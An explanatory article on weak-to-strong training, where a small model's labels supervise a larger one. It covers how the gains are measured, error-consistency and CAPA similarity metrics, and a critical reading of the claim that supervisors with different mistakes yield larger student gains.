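# Supervisor–student similarity and complementary knowledge as predictors of weak-to-strong gains

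## What is weak-to-strong training, and what counts as a gain?

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model (the strong student) learns a task from labels written by a less capable model (the weak supervisor). A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "correct" or "incorrect" for a proposed answer to a science question. Some of the supervisor's labels are wrong, and the student trains without seeing the true answers, but it often ends up more accurate than its supervisor. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. A team at OpenAI introduced the procedure in December 2023 to study, using the models then available, how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

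The size of the improvement varies widely between tasks and between pairs of models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) proposes that part of this variation depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. The supervisor's labels help when they are correct on questions the student gets wrong, so they add little if both models fail on the same questions. Judging this proposal requires knowing how the procedure works and how improvement is measured, because research groups have measured it in different ways that can reverse the ranking of two supervisors.

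### From true labels to weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, began with pretrained language models: models that have learned to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, but have had no training on the task at hand. Fine-tuning is a short further round of training on examples of one task. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Split the task's examples into two halves and fine-tune a small model on the first half, using the true labels. This model becomes the weak supervisor.
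2. Run the supervisor on the second half, which it has not seen, and record its predictions as weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the true ones.

The experimenters then score the student on separate test questions against the true answers. The split in the first step matters because the supervisor can remember answers from its own training examples, which would make its labels for them more accurate than its labels for new questions. Burns and colleagues also kept questions that shared a passage or a premise in the same half. They turned each of their language datasets into yes-or-no questions with the two answers about equally common, so that guessing scores about 50%. They used the supervisor's probabilities as labels, so a label might be "0.8 likely to be correct" rather than just "correct".

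The weak supervisor stands in for people. Developers currently steer language models largely by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future system that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human rater could reliably check for safety. Researchers can't yet test human supervision of such a system, so they have a small model supervise a large one instead.

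The analogy is imperfect, and Burns and colleagues name two differences that probably make the results look better than they should. First, future models will have learned a great deal about how people think and write, so they may copy human errors more closely than today's large models copy a small model's errors. Second, today's models pretrain on text that contains human answers to many similar questions, which may make good answers easier to elicit than on a task no person can do.

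### Why copying can beat the original

A student model trained only to match its supervisor's labels can still do better than the supervisor. With unlimited data, a student flexible enough to fit the weak labels perfectly would reproduce the supervisor, including its errors, and gain nothing over it. Real students train on limited data for a few passes, so they learn some parts of the labels more easily than others.

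Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong and nothing in the questions indicates which. The student cannot learn a rule for the errors, but it can learn the rule behind the correct labels, and if it does, it will correctly answer questions that its supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues tried this on SciQ, a set of science questions, by randomly flipping true labels until they were only as accurate as a weak model's. Students trained on these labels scored well above the labels' accuracy. In a companion experiment, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce all its errors, and the student hardly improved on the supervisor.

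Labels from a real weak model fall between these extremes. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in fine-tuning, then fell before the first pass through the data was complete, as the student began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best point would have improved the results noticeably, but finding that point requires the true labels, which weak-to-strong training assumes are unavailable. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes from its theoretical analysis that a strong model should not be trained excessively on weak labels.

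A student can surpass its supervisor without being the stronger model. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) analysed linear regression in which teacher and student have the same capacity and follow the same training rule. The student still beats the teacher when the number of teacher-labelled examples is in an intermediate range. With too few examples, the student receives too little signal, and with too many, it inherits the teacher's noise. Linear regression is very different from a language model, but the result means that a student outperforming its supervisor is, on its own, weak evidence that the student already had superior knowledge.

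### Three ways to count a gain

Two other models serve as comparisons. The initial student is the strong model before it has seen any of the supervisor's labels, with only a simple classifier fitted on top to give yes-or-no answers. The strong ceiling is the same strong model after fine-tuning on true labels. Burns and colleagues describe its accuracy intuitively as "everything the strong model knows" about the task.

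With these in place there are three common measures:

- Student gain is the accuracy of the trained student minus that of the initial student.
- Gain over the supervisor is the accuracy of the trained student minus that of the supervisor.
- Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the gain over the supervisor divided by the distance from the supervisor to the strong ceiling.

If the initial student scores 70%, the supervisor 75%, the trained student 80% and the ceiling 85%, the student gain is 10 points and the gain over the supervisor is 5 points. The supervisor is 10 points below the ceiling, so PGR is 5 divided by 10, or 50%. Goel and colleagues report similar figures across 15 datasets and 12 pairs of models. Initial students averaged 75.1%, with supervisors 4.1 points above that, trained students 7.4 points above and ceilings 11.2 points above. On average, trained students therefore finished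 3.3 points ahead of their supervisors, and PGR computed from these averages is about 46%.

Which supervisor is best can depend on the measure used. The table below compares three invented supervisors for the same student, which starts at 70% and has a ceiling of 85%.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Trained student's accuracy | Student gain | Gain over the supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
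| A | 75% | 80% | 10 points | 5 points | 50% |
| B | 60% | 72% | 2 points | 12 points | 48% |
| C | 82% | 83% | 13 points | 1 point | 33% |

Supervisor C produces the best student but ranks last on the other two measures. Supervisor B barely improves the student, yet the student's gain over its supervisor is largest with B because B's accuracy is so low.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports a very similar case in real data, in which two supervisors each trained the same 14-billion-parameter student on SciQ (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough guide to its size). GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was 64.7% accurate and produced a student that was 77.9% accurate. A 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor was 83.8% accurate and produced a student that was 88.1% accurate. The ceiling was 93.4% in both cases. Gain over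 the supervisor is 13.2 points for GPT-2 and 4.3 for the larger supervisor, while PGR is nearly equal, at 46% and 45%. But the student had the same starting accuracy both times, so its student gain was 10.2 points higher under the larger supervisor, which is the better choice if the goal is an accurate model.

Ranking students by PGR can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy gain. In an image-recognition experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, to supervise two stronger vision models. One reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The second gained more over AlexNet (7.6 points against 4.1), but its PGR was lower (41.5% against 57.8%) because the gap between AlexNet and its ceiling was larger.

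Neither PGR nor the gain over the supervisor depends on the student's accuracy before training, so both can be positive even when training made the student worse. If a student starts at 70% and drops to 68% after training with a 60% supervisor, it still beats the supervisor by 8 points. In chess, where pretraining had already exposed the models to many games, Burns and colleagues found that some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues had the same problem with supervisors that were less accurate than the initial student, and excluded them from their analysis.

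PGR is also sensitive to small changes in the student's score when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling, because its denominator is the gap between the two. The main test set in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) had 500 mathematics problems, so each problem counted for 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. In one comparison, the supervisor scored 11.4% and the ceiling 19.6%, so one more correct answer from the student would raise PGR by about 2.4 percentage points. With a 2-point gap, it would raise PGR by 10 points. A rerun on 5,000 problems gave similar results, but much published work reports PGR without giving the gap alongside it.

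Studies have chosen measures to suit their questions. Burns and colleagues used PGR because they wanted to know whether a student could outperform its supervisor. Goel and colleagues reported student gain because they wanted to know how much the student improved through the training. Zeinalpour and Najafi subtract the student's expected error from the supervisor's, which gives the gain over the supervisor in units of expected error. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines PGR through error and adds an "outperforming ratio", which is the error of the strong model trained directly on a limited stock of true labels, divided by the error of the weak-to-strong student. If that ratio is below 1, training the strong model on the few true labels would have worked better than using the supervisor. A property of supervisors that predicts one of these quantities may not predict the others, and Goel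 and colleagues' claim about overlapping mistakes is about student gain.

### Two explanations: elicitation and complementary knowledge

Burns and colleagues explain the gains as elicitation, meaning that the weak labels bring out knowledge the student already had. On this view, pretraining has given the strong model internal features that separate right answers from wrong ones, and the labels only have to be good enough to indicate which features the task requires. One of their experiments is consistent with this. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on true labels, and it averaged 72% accuracy over a group of language tasks. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the same kind of probe on true labels, it reached 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. Training on flawed labels had made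 the true answer easier to read from the model's activations. However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the added 6 points came from knowledge already in the model and how much came from the supervisor.

Elicitation doesn't account for complementary knowledge, which is what the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong even when trained on true labels. A small model may have such knowledge because its pretraining text was different or because it learned something from the true labels in its own half of the data. Goel and colleagues propose that the student learns some of this knowledge along with the supervisor's mistakes. If so, a student could in principle combine its own knowledge with the supervisor's and exceed the strong ceiling. Goel and colleagues therefore avoid PGR, which treats that ceiling as the best achievable performance.

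Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different choices of supervisor. If elicitation explains the whole gain, the supervisor only needs to be accurate enough to indicate the task, and its other knowledge hardly matters. If complementary knowledge contributes much, a developer should look for a supervisor that is strong where the student is weak. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe a mathematical setting in which the student learns easy, task-specific features from its teacher and relies on its own broader pretraining for hard features that the teacher cannot capture.

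### The original result, and what it left open

The 2023 experiments used a series of models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The "GPT-2-level" supervisor is one of these models, not GPT-2 itself. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 trained on this supervisor's labels typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Adding an auxiliary confidence loss raised this to nearly 80%. This loss trains the student towards a mix of the weak label and the student's own current answer, rounded to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). If the weak label is 0.3, the student leans towards yes and the two are weighted equally, the training target is 0.65, so the student can keep its answer even though the supervisor disagrees. The method helped most when the gap between the models was large, and slightly hurt performance with small students.

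Results were poorer on chess puzzles and reward modelling. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and rose above 40% when the two models were close in size. For any given supervisor, it fell as the student grew, whereas on language tasks it rose. In reward modelling, a model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. This setting is the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots. Students there usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

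Burns and colleagues did not know why, and they list the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling among their open problems. Another is how much the particular errors in the weak labels matter, on which they ran one suggestive experiment. For each of several datasets, they made a number of sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as a real weak supervisor's but wrong on different questions. One set was wrong on random questions, another on the longest questions, and a third on those where the strong ceiling was least confident. PGR varied enormously from set to set. A supervisor's accuracy therefore does not by itself determine how much its student will gain, and the questions the supervisor gets wrong are an obvious place to look for the rest of the explanation. The errors in most of these sets were artificial, however, so the experiment does not show how much real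 supervisors differ in which questions they get wrong.

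## How is the overlap between two models' mistakes measured?

Researchers can find out whether two models fail on the same questions by comparing their answers, without looking inside either model. The similarity between two models' outputs is called functional similarity. Representational similarity compares their internal activations, the numbers each model computes on the way to an answer, when both process the same inputs. Goel and colleagues measured functional similarity partly because it allows comparisons between models with different designs and works for models available only through an online interface. It also suits weak-to-strong training, where the student receives the supervisor's answers but not its activations.

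Similar outputs do not prove that two models work the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort, which work through a list differently but always return the same result. They conclude that similar errors are necessary for two systems to share a strategy, but not sufficient.

### From raw agreement to error consistency

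The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. It rises with accuracy even when the models' errors are unrelated. For example, two such models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both wrong on another 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two unrelated models with 50% accuracy agree on only 50%. The accurate pair looks more alike only because it makes fewer errors.

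Geirhos and colleagues corrected for this with error consistency, which they introduced to compare image classifiers with people. They took the formula from Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for agreement between two human raters, and applied it to whether each answer was right or wrong. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracies would reach by chance:

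chance agreement = (accuracy₁ × accuracy₂) + (1 − accuracy₁) × (1 − accuracy₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The score is the models' agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would. A score of 1 means they are right and wrong on the same questions, and a negative score means they agree less often than expected by chance.

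In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues had people and image classifiers name objects in pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.33. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored only 0.07 with people but 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system.

### A worked example

Suppose a student is right on 70% of a set of two-option questions, and two possible supervisors, D and E, are each right on 80%. Each supervisor's chance agreement with the student is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. Observed agreement is 80% for D and 66% for E. The accuracies and observed agreement determine the rest of the table.

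| | Supervisor D | Supervisor E |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 80% | 66% |
| Both right | 65% | 58% |
| Only the supervisor right | 15% | 22% |
| Only the student right | 5% | 12% |
| Both wrong | 15% | 8% |
| At least one right | 85% | 92% |
| Error consistency | 0.47 | 0.11 |

Error consistency is (0.80 − 0.62) ÷ 0.38 = 0.47 for D and (0.66 − 0.62) ÷ 0.38 = 0.11 for E. With the accuracies fixed, it depends only on how many questions both models get wrong. Each extra percentage point of shared errors raises it by about 0.05 and lowers the share of questions that at least one model gets right by one point. A student that perfectly combined its own correct answers with the supervisor's would therefore reach 85% accuracy with D and 92% with E.

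This links similarity to complementary knowledge, but the two aren't identical. Some of the 22% that only E gets right are questions the student would also get right after training on true labels, and these don't count as complementary knowledge. E, the less similar supervisor, also makes more mistakes on questions the student already answers correctly (12% against 5%). A student that copied its supervisor exactly would finish at 80% with either one. E is better only if the student can adopt E's correct answers while keeping more of its own.

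Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive way to read the score. They treat one model as copying whether the other is right or wrong on some fraction of questions, and as being right or wrong independently on the rest. If the two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the fraction copied. Otherwise, the score must be adjusted for the difference in accuracy to give that fraction, which then depends on which model does the copying. In the example, a score of 0.47 would require the student to copy D on 56% of questions, or D to copy the student on 43%.

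### CAPA: different wrong answers and probabilities

Error consistency records only whether each answer is right or wrong. This loses information when there are more than two options, because two models that choose different wrong answers count as agreeing. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six questions and three possible answers. Both models get the first five questions right and choose different wrong answers to the sixth. Their error consistency is 1, the maximum, although they gave the same answer to only five of the six questions.

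Error consistency also ignores how confident each model is. Goel and colleagues consider one model that gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another that gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The probabilities are nearly the same, but the models choose different answers. If one model gives 0.99 and 0.01 while the other gives 0.51 and 0.49, they choose the same answer with very different confidence.

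Goel and colleagues introduced CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to address both problems. It keeps the formula for error consistency but replaces the two quantities that go into it. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. For each question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products:

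observed agreement = average over questions of [p₁(option 1) × p₂(option 1) + p₁(option 2) × p₂(option 2) + …]

Two models that favour different wrong answers now get little credit for agreement. For chance agreement, let m₁ and m₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and let n be the number of options in a question:

chance agreement = m₁ × m₂ + (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × average of [1 ÷ (n − 1)]

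The first part of the formula is the chance that both models pick the correct option. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option, assuming that an unrelated model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. Without the 1 ÷ (n − 1), the formula would treat any two wrong answers as the same and overstate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category, such as "healthy" or "ill". That doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because option A means something different in each question and the options can be reordered.

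On the six-question example, Mishra and colleagues calculate a CAPA of 0.45 using a version for open answers, described below. The multiple-choice formula gives 0.43.

Most of the differences between CAPA and error consistency disappear on two-option questions. These have only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong must agree, and 1 ÷ (n − 1) equals 1. If each model also gives a probability of 1 to its chosen answer, the two measures are the same. All of Goel and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments used two-option questions, so only the models' probabilities could make the measures differ in those experiments.

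A drawback of using probabilities is that CAPA then depends on the models' confidence as well as on which questions they get wrong. For example, when a model that is 90% accurate on two-option questions is compared with an exact copy of itself, CAPA is 0.90 if the model always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99, but 0.03 if it always gives 0.65. The two copies make the same mistakes in both cases. A low CAPA can therefore mean that two models make different mistakes, or just that at least one of them is unsure. This matters for the initial student, which has only a simple classifier on top and may not be very confident.

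In an example from Mishra and colleagues, two models each give probability 0.50 to the same option on three questions, but put most of the remaining probability on different options. Cohen's kappa is 1 because their top answers are identical, while CAPA is −0.13.

### Jensen-Shannon distance and error correlation

Jensen-Shannon distance also compares probabilities. It measures how far each model's probabilities lie from the average of the two, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In Goel and colleagues' examples of confidence, it separates the two pairs of models better than CAPA does. The two nearly undecided models are 0.02 apart, while the confident model and the undecided one are 0.52 apart. CAPA's observed agreement is almost the same for both pairs, at 0.50 and 0.51.

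Jensen-Shannon distance doesn't correct for accuracy. Two accurate models both give most of their probability to the correct answers, which makes them look alike even if their few errors are unrelated. Goel and colleagues rejected it as their main measure for this reason, and describe correcting it for accuracy as an open problem. They also considered replacing the probability of agreement in the CAPA formula with Jensen-Shannon distance, but decided the result would be hard to interpret.

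Error correlation is closer to error consistency. It is the ordinary correlation between the two models' results, with each answer coded as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In the worked example it is 0.49 for supervisor D and 0.11 for E, almost the same as their error consistency. Like error consistency, it ignores both confidence and the choice of wrong answer, and Goel and colleagues found it harder to extend.

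They also compared student gain with error consistency, CAPA and Jensen-Shannon distance in turn, to check whether the choice of measure affected their weak-to-strong results. The overall trend was the same with all three. CAPA correlated most strongly with student gain, and Jensen-Shannon distance gave the noisiest results. The probabilities in CAPA added little to what error consistency already showed, so differences in confidence are unlikely to explain the result.

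### The score depends on accuracy

Error consistency still depends on the models' accuracies after the correction for chance, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. The share of questions on which two models agree can be at most 1 minus the difference between their accuracies. A supervisor at 80% and a student at 70% can therefore agree on at most 90% of questions. They would agree on 62% by chance, so their highest possible score is (0.90 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 0.74. Supervisor D's 0.47 is nearly two thirds of that maximum.

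Klein and colleagues point out that comparisons between people and image classifiers have often ignored this limit. ResNet-50 and people scored 0.07, but the people were right on about 78% of those pictures and ResNet-50 on only 18%, so the highest possible score was roughly 0.12. The low score reflects the large difference in accuracy at least as much as any difference in which pictures were hard for each. Even Goel and colleagues overlook the limit in one illustration, where two-option models with accuracies of 20% and 80% agree on half the questions, although such models can agree on at most 40%.

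The score also has a lower limit, which is −0.32 in the worked example because the two models must agree on at least 50% of questions. They reach it when they never both get the same question wrong. Goel and colleagues suggest rescaling negative scores so that the least similar pair possible gets −1, but they consider this unnecessary for models trained to be accurate, which always agree to some extent.

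Error consistency gives odd results when a model is almost always right. It is 0 if only one of the two models makes mistakes, however many it makes, and undefined if neither does. Klein and colleagues recommend using questions on which accuracy is around 75%, and no more than 90%.

Two supervisors can have the same error consistency with a student but differ in how much the student can learn from them. Suppose that both have an error consistency of 0 with a student that is 70% accurate, and that one supervisor is 90% accurate and the other 60%. The more accurate supervisor is wrong together with the student on 3% of questions, and the less accurate one on 12%. A large difference in accuracy also limits how similar the models can be, and it gives the student more to gain when the supervisor is the more accurate of the two. An experiment could therefore find that students gain more from less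 similar supervisors simply because those supervisors were more accurate. Any test of whether dissimilarity itself predicts gains has to account for accuracy separately.

### Hard questions

Two models can also share errors because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models are each right on 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, and their errors are unrelated within each half. Both models are 75% accurate overall, so the formula expects them to agree on 62.5% of questions. Because their errors are concentrated in the hard half, they actually agree on 70.5%, which gives an error consistency of 0.21.

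How much this matters depends on why the overlap is being measured. The supervisor's labels will be wrong on the questions both models miss, whatever the reason. But a score of 0.21 would be poor evidence that the models have similar training data or work in similar ways. It would also be a poor reason to look for another supervisor, because any supervisor of similar accuracy would probably struggle with the same questions.

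One remedy is to estimate chance agreement from other models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, do this for a related measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer. For each pair among 38 models, they use the other 36 to estimate how likely two wrong answers to a given question are to match. If one wrong option is especially popular, a pair's agreement on it counts less.

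That correction has no effect on two-option questions, where two wrong answers are always the same. Removing the effect of difficulty on these questions would require estimating how often other models get each one wrong, which neither error consistency nor CAPA does.

### Small samples

Error consistency is noisy because it depends heavily on the few questions that the models get wrong. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of questions at random from the test, with repeats, until it is as large as the original, then recalculate the score, and they repeat this many times. The range that contains the middle 95% of these scores is the confidence interval. In simulations with a true score of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. When there were few questions and accuracy was close to 0% or 100%, the estimates were also too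 low on average.

They then applied the method to an earlier comparison of 52 image models with people. The main conclusion, that people are more consistent with one another than the models are with people, still held. The models' ranking was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 questions per model and say the same bootstrapping works for CAPA. Goel and colleagues measured similarity on validation sets of 1,000 questions. An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so an interval 0.2 wide at 400 questions would be about 0.13 wide at 1,000. That is narrow enough to separate supervisor D's 0.47 from E's 0.11, though perhaps not 0.47 from 0.40.

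When a study compares many pairs of models, the pairs are not independent, because they share models. Tieman and Markou's 38 models form 703 pairs, and each model appears in 37 of them, so one unusual model affects all 37. Tieman and Markou therefore resample models instead of pairs when they estimate uncertainty. Goel and colleagues' 12 pairs have the same problem, since they combine only four weak models with three strong ones.

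### Answers without fixed options

Both measures need answers that can be marked right or wrong, and the multiple-choice version of CAPA also needs a fixed list of options. For questions with a short open answer, such as a number, Goel and colleagues suggest a simpler version. Observed agreement is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer. Chance agreement is the product of their accuracies, because two unrelated models are very unlikely to give the same wrong answer when there are no options.

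This doesn't work for longer text. Two essays or programs can be equally good, or share the same flaw, without having a sentence in common. Goel and colleagues note that existing automatic comparisons of text are sensitive to wording and style, and they leave a measure for free text to future work. Reward modelling is easier because the model only picks one of two chatbot answers.

Tieman and Markou take a different approach to free text, using file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so if two models' responses share patterns, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. To remove the part of the saving that comes only from which characters each model uses, they repeat the calculation with the bytes shuffled as a control. They measure the remaining difference on open-ended prompts, then test whether it predicts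 how often the same models give the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks.

Models whose text differed more by this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Similarity of meaning alone, measured with a separate language model, had no clear relationship with shared errors after controlling for accuracy. Differences in free text therefore help somewhat in predicting which models fail together, but the correlation is too weak to replace a direct comparison of their mistakes.

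## Do students gain more from supervisors that make different mistakes?

Goel and colleagues trained students on 15 language tasks, and the students gained most on the tasks where, before training, their answers had least in common with the supervisor's. The experiment gives little evidence on whether a developer would get a better student on a particular task by choosing the supervisor whose mistakes differ most from the student's, because on any one task the supervisors were all about equally similar to the student.

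### The experiment

The four supervisors had between 1 and 3 billion parameters: Google's Gemma 2 2B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B, Microsoft's phi-2 and a small Llama 3.2 model from Meta. The three students had 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Training all 12 supervisor–student pairs on each of the 15 tasks took 180 runs.

Burns and colleagues had used the same tasks in 2023. Some are science questions or questions about a passage. Others ask whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, or whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Where a question had several wrong answers, Goel and colleagues kept one at random, so every task became a choice between two options. Each task had 10,000 training questions, 1,000 validation questions and 5,000 test questions. Goel and colleagues followed the 2023 procedure but added one step.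 Before the student saw any weak labels, they measured CAPA between the supervisor and the initial student on the validation questions, to forecast the gain from their similarity. They then fine-tuned the student on the supervisor's labels for three passes and measured the gain on the test questions. To reduce computation, they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged.

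The student trained with the auxiliary confidence loss from the 2023 experiments, which mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own rounded answer. The weight on the student's answer starts low and rises early in training. The cut-off for rounding also adapts during training.

The choice of loss could affect the result because it determines how the student learns from questions where the two models disagree, and dissimilar models disagree often. When the student is already confident in a different answer, this loss reduces the influence of the supervisor's label, whether that label is right or wrong. All the reported runs used this loss, so the relationship between similarity and gain might be stronger or weaker under plain training on the supervisor's labels.

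### What the correlations leave explained

Similarity and student gain had a correlation of −0.85 across the runs. This is a strong relationship, in which students tended to gain less when they were more similar to their supervisors. Similarity accounts for about 72% of the variation in gains (the square of the correlation).

But similarity and gain both depend partly on how accurate the two models are. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which measures how similarity and gain are related after removing what the accuracy gap (the supervisor's accuracy minus the student's) predicts about each. The partial correlation was −0.35 (p < 0.01). Squared, this means similarity accounts for about 12% of the variation in gains that the accuracy gap does not explain.

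If both correlations describe the same 180 runs, they limit how much similarity can add to the accuracy gap as a predictor of gains. Let g be the share of the variation in gains that the accuracy gap explains alone. Similarity explains 12% of the remainder, so the two together explain g + 0.12 × (1 − g). This total must be at least the 72% that similarity explains alone, so g is at least 68%. The accuracy gap alone therefore predicted gains nearly as well as similarity did (a correlation of at least 0.83), and adding similarity explained at most about 4 percentage points more of the variation.

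There is a simple reason for the gap to matter so much. Suppose the student adopts a share c of the answers that only the supervisor gets right, and copies a share m of the supervisor's mistakes on questions that the student had right. Leaving aside the questions on which they agree:

student gain = c × (only the supervisor right) − m × (only the student right)

The difference between the two quantities in brackets is the accuracy gap, so the formula becomes:

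student gain = c × accuracy gap + (c − m) × (only the student right)

For given accuracies, less similar models have more questions that only one of them gets right, which makes the last term larger. Dissimilarity therefore helps only if the student takes up the supervisor's corrections more readily than the supervisor's mistakes. Supervisors D and E from the worked example are both 10 points more accurate than the student. If c is 0.8 and m is 0.3, the accuracy gap contributes 8 points with either supervisor, while dissimilarity adds 2.5 points with D and 6 points with E. If c and m were equal, dissimilarity would add nothing.

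The −0.35 is evidence that c is larger than m on average. Students' average gain of 7.4 points is further evidence, since a student that copied everything would have gained only the average accuracy gap of 4.1 points.

None of this compares similarity with the difference in the models' size as a predictor of gains. Goel and colleagues controlled only for the accuracy gap, and their models varied too little in size to test its effect well, because all the supervisors had between 1 and 3 billion parameters and all the students between 7 and 9 billion. Testing whether similarity predicts gains better than the size difference would require supervisors with a much wider range of sizes.

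### Evidence about tasks more than supervisors

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between two models "depends mostly on the task". Their main chart has a separate line for each of the 12 supervisor–student pairs, comparing that pair's results across 15 tasks. All the lines slope downwards, meaning that gains tended to be smaller on tasks where the two models were more similar. But the 12 pairs worked on the same tasks, so the lines are weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be. If a task happened to combine low similarity with a large gain for one pair, it probably did so for the others too.

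They present the finding as a partial explanation of why gains differ so much between tasks, a question Burns and colleagues had left open. A developer with one supervisor and several possible tasks could measure similarity on each task and expect larger gains where similarity is low.

Choosing between supervisors requires the correlation within each task, which can differ from the correlation across tasks. Suppose that within each task, the four supervisors produce the same gain regardless of their similarity to the student. The correlation across all runs could still be −0.85 if tasks with lower average similarity had higher average gains.

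The 180 runs allow a first look at the relationship between similarity and gain within a task. For each task and student, one could subtract the four supervisors' average similarity and average gain from each supervisor's values, then check whether the deviations are related. Goel and colleagues don't report this calculation. It might be inconclusive, because similarity varies so little within a task that many of the differences between supervisors could be measurement noise.

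The small number of tasks also makes the −0.35 less certain than p < 0.01 suggests. A correlation of that size needs more than about 50 observations to reach p < 0.01, so the test must have counted runs, not tasks. The 95% interval would be about −0.47 to −0.21 if the 180 runs were independent, but about −0.74 to +0.22, which includes zero, if only the 15 tasks counted as observations. Runs on the same task are neither independent nor identical, so the right interval is somewhere between these two. Even with only 15 observations, the interval for the −0.85 would be about −0.95 to −0.60.

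### The initial student counts twice

The similarity score depends on the initial student's answers, and the gain is calculated by subtracting the initial student's accuracy. Low similarity can therefore be linked to high gain for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's particular mistakes.

A hypothetical student model reliably answers some questions correctly and guesses on the rest. The reliable share is 20% on one task and 80% on another. On both tasks, the supervisor is 5 percentage points more accurate than the student and correctly answers every question that the student reliably gets right.

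| | Task the student barely grasps | Task the student handles well |
|---|---|---|
| Initial student's accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Supervisor's accuracy | 65% | 95% |
| Accuracy gap | 5 points | 5 points |
| Error consistency | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Most the student could gain | 40 points | 10 points |

Similarity is lower on the task the student barely grasps, because the student's guesses match the supervisor's answers only by chance. The student also has much more to gain on that task. Controlling for the accuracy gap can't remove this link between low similarity and room for improvement, because the gap is the same on both tasks.

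A student model that performs poorly on a task may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have that knowledge in its internal features and need only some training to use it. Goel and colleagues point out that their similarity measure can't capture this latent knowledge. Low similarity between the supervisor and the initial student therefore doesn't mean that the supervisor has knowledge the student lacks even in latent form. Telling the two cases apart requires a comparison with the strong ceiling, which Goel and colleagues made separately.

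Chance can also link similarity and gain. If the classifier on top of the strong model happens to fit badly in one run, the initial student will agree less with its supervisor, and the gain from later training will look larger. Goel and colleagues measured similarity and gain on separate questions, which prevents a few odd questions from affecting both, but a badly fitted classifier performs badly on both sets. Fitting two classifiers independently, and using one to measure similarity and the other to measure gain, would remove that link.

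The same similarity score can also mean different things on easy and hard tasks. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studies groups of models that vote on whether to approve something. It shows that equal agreement scores can hide very different underlying correlations when the models' approval rates differ. It assumes that each model's decision depends on whether a hidden score passes a threshold. Under that assumption, two models whose hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5 would get an error consistency of 0.33 if both were 50% accurate, and 0.25 if both were 90% accurate.

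That distortion probably didn't produce Goel and colleagues' result, because it works in the opposite direction. It lowers similarity on the tasks where students are accurate and have little to gain. But it also means that CAPA scores from different tasks are not strictly comparable, and nearly all the evidence consists of comparisons between tasks.

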